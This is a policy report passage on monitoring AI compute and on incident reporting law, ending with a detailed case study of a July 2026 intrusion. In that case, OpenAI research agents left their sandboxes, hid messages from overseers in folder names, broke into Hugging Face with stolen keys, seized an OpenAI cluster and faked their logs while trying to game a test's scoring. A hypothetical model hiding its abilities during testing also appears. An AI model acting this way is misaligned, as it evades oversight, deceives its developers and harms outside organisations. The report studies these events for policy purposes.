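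For climate reasons, the European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. A few hundred AI chips are enough to reach that threshold, so every frontier cluster in the EU should exceed it. But operators do not have to report how many AI chips a site has or who uses them, and an annual energy total would not reveal a month of training. National rules also serve climate goals. In Germany, data centres that open from July 2026 must reuse 10% of their energy, and those that open from July 2028 must reuse 20%, according to HWG LLP's *Energy Advisory*.

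Adding three questions to the European form, on the number of AI chips, their type and the operator's largest customers, would turn it into a basic register of clusters. Operators already have to file the form, so this would add little paperwork. Lawmakers would need a new legal basis, because the current one, a law on energy efficiency, does not obviously allow officials to ask about customers.

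Under a May 2025 plan, China's industry ministry is building a national system that connects computing centres and uses standard identifiers for their resources. The system is meant to help customers find spare capacity. Officials could also learn a good deal from it about the country's clusters, but China has no publicly known requirement to report large training runs.

### Monitoring for export control

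Washington has put far more effort into finding out whether Chinese companies are using American chips. Until recently, this effort did not cover cloud computing. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

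The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Commerce Department never enforced it. A new rule formally replaced it on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

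Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need the licence if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres and exporters must also investigate who owns and controls their customers, which involves much the same work as the customer checks proposed in 2024.

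Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers far more than frontier training. It also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, and so handles distributed training better than the 2023 order did.

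BIS says its rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) A Chinese hospital that rents 800 chips abroad to study X-rays triggers the licence requirement, while an American company that trains a dangerous model in Texas does not need a licence or even have to send a form. Monitoring for safety would instead start with the largest training runs, regardless of the developer's nationality.

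Congress may soon require chip tracking as well. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control bills. Faisal reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed, but Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

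According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), exporters could comply through inspections, company statements or location signals. These differ greatly in strength, since a company statement is only a promise. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips.

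Nvidia's behaviour since then supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). It plans to apply the new remote-access rules worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no starting date for the software requirement.

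Safety monitoring could reuse some of these measures, since a regulator that knows where the chips are has a better idea of where to look for undeclared training. But the two purposes also conflict. A treaty of the kind proposed in Venice would require China to let others check its large clusters, and Chinese officials have little reason to accept tracking devices that the United States introduced to keep chips away from them. Equipment for such a treaty would probably have to come from a body that both governments trust, or use methods that require less trust, such as traffic fingerprinting.

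### Privacy, security and power

The privacy objection is that records of computing reveal what people are working on. A drug company's sudden order for 5,000 chips could tell a rival that a project is going well, and a government could use customer records to look for critics. Egan and Heim's design limits the commercial risk because the provider counts chip-hours and does not inspect the customer's files. A high threshold, such as 69 million chip-hours, removes most of the political risk because very few critics rent that much computing. The current export rule offers less protection because its threshold is 750 chips and it includes a duty to investigate the customer's owners.

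Equipment that lets an inspector tell training from other work might also let the inspector steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from the physical traces of a chip at work. In their own measurements, the detector worked almost as well with only one in every 256 data points, which suggests that inspectors could use slower probes that record much less. Someone would still have to test how much a slow recording reveals about the model before a developer could reasonably agree to it.

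A full list of large clusters would also help a saboteur or a foreign air force. McKernon and colleagues left locations out of their model register for this reason, but a compute monitor needs them. The sites are too big to keep secret, so the sensitive information is what each one contains and who uses it. Officials could store those details separately from the addresses and let only a few people combine them.

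The objection about power is harder to answer. If one government can locate most of the world's AI chips, and one company's software reports on them, both gain influence over everyone who depends on those chips. Reporting can also lead to direct control of the chips. Foster intends to propose a stricter law requiring an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect. A government with that power could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also cut off a foreign hospital during a trade dispute or a newspaper it disliked.

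Supporters can reply that computing power is already concentrated in a few companies, and that without monitoring, only those companies know how it is used. This is a fair argument for reports, which give the public's representatives some of the same knowledge, but it does not justify a remote off-switch. A legislature could require reports and inspections while forbidding devices that disable chips, or allow such devices only with a court order. For exported chips, a domestic court order would not reassure the buyer's government, which might reasonably want a say in when anyone uses the switch.

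## Incident reporting: what should be reported, when and to whom

Even with a complete list of chips and models, officials would not know that one of those models had wiped a hospital's records unless someone told them. The IDAIS-Venice statement calls for incident reporting but does not define an incident or say who should report one.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, spent more than 18 months discussing definitions, according to its *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm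 to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

Larkspur's model Heron can illustrate the terms. Suppose a hospital uses a tool built on Heron to suggest doses of medicine.

| Term | OECD meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Actual harm | The tool suggests too high a dose and a patient falls ill |
| Serious incident | A death, serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The patient dies |
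| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope | Hundreds of hospitals give the same wrong dose, and emergency wards overflow |
| Hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to an incident | The tool sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms |
| Near miss | An event that could have led to an incident; a type of hazard | A nurse notices the wrong dose in time |

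Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, so their definition makes what the nurse caught an incident, while the OECD's makes it a hazard. Two countries using these two definitions could therefore publish very different totals for the same events.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion in London in December 2025, in which 36 experts identified two further disputes. Definitions differ on whether they include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended or only malfunctions, and on whether they include gradual effects such as job losses or only distinct events. The OECD's definition includes misuse. It also includes harm during development, so an event inside a laboratory can be an incident.

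### What each kind of report can show

Mandatory schemes usually cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. The authority knows who sent each report and can ask them for more information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Officials can learn from such reports that a product is hurting people, but they learn little about mistakes that someone caught in time.

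People are more likely to describe those mistakes in confidential voluntary reports. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway, for example, can explain what confused her. These reports are good evidence of how things go wrong, but they don't reliably show how often, because a rise in their number may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them.

Public incident databases compile events from the news. They are useful for seeing the range of harms, but they miss events that journalists did not hear about or did not find interesting.

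*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from citizens. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, however, only 10% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told a government agency, while 81% had told the shop or service provider and 26% the manufacturer. A public hotline would therefore miss most complaints about AI unless companies passed them on.

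Reports from different places are also hard to combine if they answer different questions. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29 for a common form, seven of which are compulsory. Countries can use the form for mandatory or voluntary reports.

### Counting incidents from the news

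The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 18,935 around 10 November, an increase of some 28 a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD does not verify the articles.

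The total mixes harm with tests and predictions, and probably counts some events twice. Among the entries for 1 December, one "hazard" is a forecast that superintelligent AI could cut the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion, and another is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. One "incident" combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with real attacks on the Canadian government. A breach of Canadian government networks also has a separate entry.

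News reports of AI incidents have increased, but so has AI news overall. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026) found that incidents were a stable share of all AI events, and the OECD now says their share of AI news has fallen. That is weak evidence that AI has become safer, since journalists may be writing more about other AI topics, such as share prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes, some of which are losing attention relative to others. A news-based count can miss a harm that still occurs but is no longer reported because readers have grown used to it.

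The AI Incident Database, a separate project run by a non-profit, relies on human editors and is much smaller. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the figures for past years change because editors keep adding old cases.

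*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. About fifteen concern Kosovo, because Atherton became curious about fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Measuring that would also require knowing how often people used each system, and only the companies have those figures.

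### Choosing which events to report

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries. They conclude that one system can rarely both help people learn from mistakes and hold them to account, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. They suggest governments may need separate systems for the two purposes.

In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none, so a rule limited to major harm would have missed almost all of them. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports of severe incidents and voluntary reports of near misses. Voluntary reporting of near misses makes sense for hospitals, where thousands of people might report, but less sense for frontier AI, where a few companies see the most important near misses and have good reasons to keep them private. A better rule would require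 companies to report a short list of near misses, including any escape from a secure test environment, and promise not to punish them for reporting one.

The list of reportable incidents should not include ordinary test failures, because developers test models in order to make them fail. The models that broke into the simulated British network did what the testers had asked. If a model leaves the simulation and breaks into a real company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the authority should hear about it. Harder cases fall in between, such as a model that behaves unexpectedly but stays within its test environment. Developers could include these in a regular summary unless the behaviour suggested a danger to people outside.

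Vague rules make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how car makers responded to American regulators' requests for documents by denying that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified. Data-breach laws in some US states exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

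### Who reports, and how soon

Information about an AI incident is usually spread among several organisations. Larkspur has the logs and knows how it trained Heron, the software company that built the dosing tool knows what it changed, and the hospital knows what happened to the patient. The Future Society notes that contracts often prevent such companies from seeing each other's data, and each can claim that the fault lies elsewhere. If only Larkspur had to report, the patient's illness might go unreported because Larkspur might never learn of it.

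American aviation avoids this problem by collecting reports from many sources. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the government's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. For AI, the developer and any business that offers a service built on its model could both be required to report to the same address. The US Coast Guard runs a centre like this, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and passes each to the right agency.

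US cybersecurity shows the risk of having many agencies set separate reporting requirements. Twenty-two federal agencies had at least 45 such requirements by 2023, some of which duplicated one another. Duplicate reports take up a company's time when it needs to be dealing with the break-in.

An early incident report may contain errors, but waiting to resolve them may make the report useless. Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in stages. Soon after discovering the problem, a company would tell the authority what had happened, whether it was still happening and what the company had switched off. It would send causes and corrections later. The deadline should run from when an employee has good reason to suspect an incident. If it ran from the end of the company's investigation, the company could delay the report by investigating slowly.

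### Confidentiality and investigation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for confidential reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system. NASA removes details that identify the reporter, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and NASA regularly warns the industry of hazards.

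NASA also runs a confidential system of the same design for reports of railway near misses, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join more readily, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Confidential reporting by individual employees might still work, since an engineer may want to report a problem that her employer would prefer to hide.

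Confidentiality should have limits. An authority can't ask further questions if it doesn't know who sent a report, and a patient seeking compensation needs to know which product caused the injury. It would be reasonable to keep an employee's name secret and publish the product's name after a severe incident.

Once an incident is reported, someone must investigate it. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, and it lets companies and outside experts take part. AI has no equivalent body with the same experience. The Future Society sees expertise and legal power split between different bodies, which also makes it hard to choose an authority for a register. An independent investigator could borrow staff from the AI safety institutes and leave penalties to the regulators. It would need a legal right to see logs and examine the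 model; otherwise it would depend on companies' goodwill.

### Learning before a catastrophe

Supporters of incident reporting expect it to help developers and officials prevent a catastrophe by learning from smaller failures. Wei and Heim draw on normal accident theory, the idea that complex systems will eventually have severe accidents. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. Studying near misses may reveal faults that can be fixed before they kill anyone.

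Incident reporting can help prevent a disaster if smaller incidents of the same kind come first. Accidents often have such precursors, and a model that repeatedly escapes test environments is a clear warning. A deliberate biological attack might have none, because earlier models could not help the attacker and the first model that could might be enough. Reporting therefore protects better against accidents than against a determined attacker using a new capability.

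People also have to notice the precursors. According to The Future Society, AI incidents mostly come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits. A wrong dose may look like a bad reaction to the medicine, and a model that hides its abilities during a test may leave no sign. People can't report events they haven't recognised, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor models in use.

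The evidence on how honestly organizations report incidents is mixed. Airlines report most collisions with wildlife, perhaps because pilots aren't blamed for them. Reporting is much less reliable when it could cost the reporting organization money, as the car makers and the encryption loophole show. Some companies even keep fewer records so that a court would find less evidence.

The information in an incident report is useful only if someone acts on it. In aviation, people study the reports and issue warnings. The Future Society cautions that a reporting duty without enforcement documents incidents faster without preventing them. But a duty to report may help even if officials do little with the reports. Wei and Heim cite research that found complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% after American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. The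 companies may have improved their security to avoid having to file a report. This effect would come from deterrence rather than lessons drawn from the reports, and it depends on companies expecting to be found out if they stay silent.

### Flooding, lawsuits and attackers

Opponents worry that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Suppose Heron handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million causes or nearly causes harm. That would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, from one model. ASRS has received only slightly more, an average of about 40,000 a year, from all of American aviation. Officials could not investigate every report, but they could require immediate reports of severe or unfamiliar events and monthly totals for the rest. Some international systems already filter incidents. For example, countries report nuclear incidents to the International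 Atomic Energy Agency if they may hold lessons for others, and deal with the rest at home.

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Doctors share this fear, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes "safe harbours", rules that protect a company from liability arising from its participation in reporting. The protection should cover the report and not the underlying facts, so that an injured patient could still obtain Heron's logs from Larkspur in court. The paper also notes that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing thoroughly. To prevent this, the law would have to require a minimum set of tests as well as disclosure of the results.

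The security objection is the hardest to answer. A detailed account of how someone got Heron to write a computer virus would help the next person do it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests sending different information to different recipients: technical details of the model to government only, and information about risks to experts and to developers who share their own. This protects trade secrets well, but the description of the misuse is often the dangerous part, and it would reach more people than the technical details. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can wait to publish it until the company has fixed it. Wei and Heim note that AI faults are harder to fix, since a fault may appear only some of the time. Reports of dangerous misuse should therefore go first to a small security team, which could warn other developers without circulating the full method.

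### Four cases

A criminal uses Heron to imitate a company director's voice and steals $2 million. Heron did what its user asked, so a definition limited to malfunctions would exclude the theft. It is an incident under the OECD's definition, because misuse counts as use and financial loss counts as harm. The victim and the bank will probably learn of the theft before Larkspur does. Fraud of this kind is common (27 of the 148 new entries in Atherton's list concern scams), so reporting each case individually would add little. Larkspur could instead report totals and separately describe any new method that got past its safeguards.

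In a laboratory test, Heron detects that it is being tested and hides its ability to break into computers. The testers discover this, and nobody is harmed. Under the OECD's definition this is a hazard, and probably a serious one if the hidden ability could lead to deaths. It isn't obviously a near miss, because no particular accident almost happened. A law based on actual harm would not cover it, though the Beijing signatories made deceiving regulators one of their red lines. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists evidence of deception among the things that developers should report. Developers should have to report it, because outsiders have no other way to learn of it and other developers may have been deceived in the same way.

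A welfare office's chatbot, built on Heron, gives 40,000 people slightly wrong advice, and each loses $50. The total is again $2 million, but hardly anyone will complain about $50, and an official who receives one complaint will see a small mistake. A rule that required a report for each event above a certain loss would never apply here. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in their definitions partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. The definition helps only if someone adds up the incidents, and the welfare office is in the best position to do so because it can compare the chatbot's advice with the payments people should have received.

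Finally, suppose Larkspur has published Heron's weights. A stranger removes the model's refusals, and someone else uses the altered copy to shut down a city's water pumps for two days. This is an incident, but because the disruption is reversible, it may not be a *serious* incident under the OECD's definition unless the shortage also seriously harms people or property. Larkspur has no logs because the copy ran on someone else's machine, and the people who altered and used it will not report themselves. Only the water company is likely to file a report, and it may not know that the attackers used AI. The Future Society suggests adding questions about AI to existing reporting systems. If the water company already has to report cyberattacks, its form could include a question about signs of AI use, and investigators could then try to identify the model.

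## Incident reporting in national law and between governments

Since 1 January 2026, frontier developers have had to report some AI incidents to the state of California. The duty comes from SB 53, and New York and Illinois have copied its central definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four events that count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
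- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

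Few incidents fit this definition. Larkspur would not have to report that a spy had copied Heron's weights if nobody got hurt. It also would not have to report the voice-cloning theft or the bad welfare advice described earlier, and it would have to report the attack on the water pumps only if the attack caused catastrophic damage. The test in which Heron hid its hacking ability might count, because the testers were measuring hacking and had not designed the test to provoke concealment.

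SB 53's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly. Under that definition, a theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. But this definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not affect what their employer must report.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

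New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same definition and four items, but its deadline is 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. According to the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours can run from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

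| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Cal OES; a suitable emergency or police authority in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's new AI office; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
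| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network incident above a set level of damage | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Reports go to the authorities, not the public | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |

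Both American laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only a *large* one can be fined for failing to, which the table doesn't show. Larkspur, with $5 billion from investors and no sales, would not count as large, so it would break the law by not reporting an incident but would face no fine under it.

Illinois's SB 315 applies from 2027. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the state's emergency management and homeland security agency will administer the law in consultation with the attorney general. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, and an auditor who reads a company's logs may find an incident that the company overlooked or decided not to report.

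The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death or serious illness is enough. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report these incidents. Makers of high-risk systems will have to report them to national authorities once the postponed rules on those systems apply.

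The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. California's rule, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes as tiered by severity, has only two tiers, and the faster one requires imminent danger of death or serious injury.

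China has the shortest deadlines, but its rules are about computer networks, not AI. Since November 2025, operators have had to report incidents that, for example, expose the personal data of a million people or cause direct losses of 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). The cause can be an attack, a software fault or a human mistake. An operator that had taken reasonable precautions and reports promptly may escape punishment, a sensible incentive that the American laws lack. A separate rule requires providers of generative AI services to report illegal content they find in their models' output. Neither rule would cover a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory without damaging anything.

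South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its compute threshold to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

### The intrusion of July 2026

The first serious test of these definitions was an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a service called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others did the same, and the package service became a message board. By 26 May an agent had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the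 internet for it.

In late May an OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the people who handled the next stage did not know how much it mattered. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt it, wiping the message board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, where they hid messages in folder names.

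The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code (the "flag"). OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what the models could do. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they could work out from material published online. But they had also read that the test checked *how* a model found the flag, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version did not include it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

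On 10 July an agent collected 14 Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents used two previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. One agent noted that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. The agents obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. From 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

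Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to the California broadcaster KQED. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

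*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, provides the best outside evidence. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This motive fits OpenAI's account better than the early reports that the agents were stealing answers. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

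The investigation drew nearly all its data from 7–13 July, so it left out the message boards in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster. The researchers had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Did the law require a report?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the intrusion with the shared American definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. Facts that emerged in August strengthen the case for one.

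The agents got administrator access to machines at OpenAI and could perhaps have reached a model's weights. The clause on stolen or altered weights does not apply, because nobody died or was injured. Without a death or injury, it would not have applied even if the agents had copied every model the company owned.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This was the right kind of event, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far too small to qualify. A lawyer could argue that a risk can "materialise" in a milder form than feared, but that would stretch the wording, because the definition specifies 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

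**Loss of control.** OpenAI had lost control of the agents in any ordinary sense, but this clause, too, requires death or bodily injury.

**Deception of the developer.** Only this clause could have required a report, and all its conditions have to hold at once.

This criterion requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local's summary of the METR investigation, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a clear way to deceive whoever reads them.

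The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, and they seem right. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, but nobody at OpenAI was testing whether the agents would falsify records or attack a real company.

The last condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Any improvement in a model's abilities increases the danger a little, and a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass casualties. However, OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. Having published that statement, the company would struggle to argue in court that the event demonstrated nothing about catastrophic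 risk.

Another condition comes from the definition of a frontier model, which requires training with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI says only that the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost certainly puts it above that threshold. But the statute covers a model that "was trained" with that much compute, so a model halfway through training may not count yet, and the first message board appeared during a training run.

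On the evidence available by the end of August, OpenAI probably did have to report the hack, though a careful lawyer could still argue otherwise. California's officials took the opposite view. On 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a hearing of the state assembly's privacy committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't settle whether this one was.

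The European rules treat the same incident differently. The damage may not amount to serious harm to property under the AI Act, but the code of practice separately sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If the code covers the incident, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. However, the Act covers models on the market, which included GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the break-ins and copied private test data into a public dataset. A duty to report an attack by about 700 agents might therefore depend on the 5% of activity that came from a released model. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August.

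### Who was told

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about the attack. There is no public record of a report to Cal OES, but such a report would be exempt from public-records law, so one may exist. The complaint from the European Parliament that the EU had learnt of the attack from a blog post suggests that the EU received no earlier report, or that nobody told Parliament about one.

Counted from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and 23 July in New York, if New York's law had been in force. OpenAI announced the incident publicly before both dates, so a stricter deadline would have changed little. But the authorities had no right to details such as how secure the sandbox was, when staff first saw warning signs and how the company planned to restart the tests. Arnold and Llerena list more than a dozen such questions. A report could have been complete under SB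 53 without answering any of them, because the form requires only the four items.

A reporting deadline could have mattered more in May. If the team that saw the message board had been required to tell someone outside the company, the company might have investigated more thoroughly before it restarted the tests. However, an unauthorised message board would not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, and it is unclear whether one team's observation counts as "discovery" by the company.

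California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got further with his ordinary powers. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that his office had opened an investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The Federal Trade Commission was also examining OpenAI and other developers. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. This does not contradict Cal OES's reading that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, since an attack can be foreseeable and still fall below the reporting threshold.

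Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

California has not published the number of incident reports it has received. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives no figures, but links to a portal for incident reports and for the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must normally send every three months. The first annual summary of the reports is due from January 2027 and will be anonymised and aggregated. Because so few companies are covered, it may be hard to make the summary informative without identifying them.

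Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In September a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not publishing risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, after committing itself to do so (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could spot this because the assessments are supposed to be public, but they have no comparable way to notice a missing incident report.

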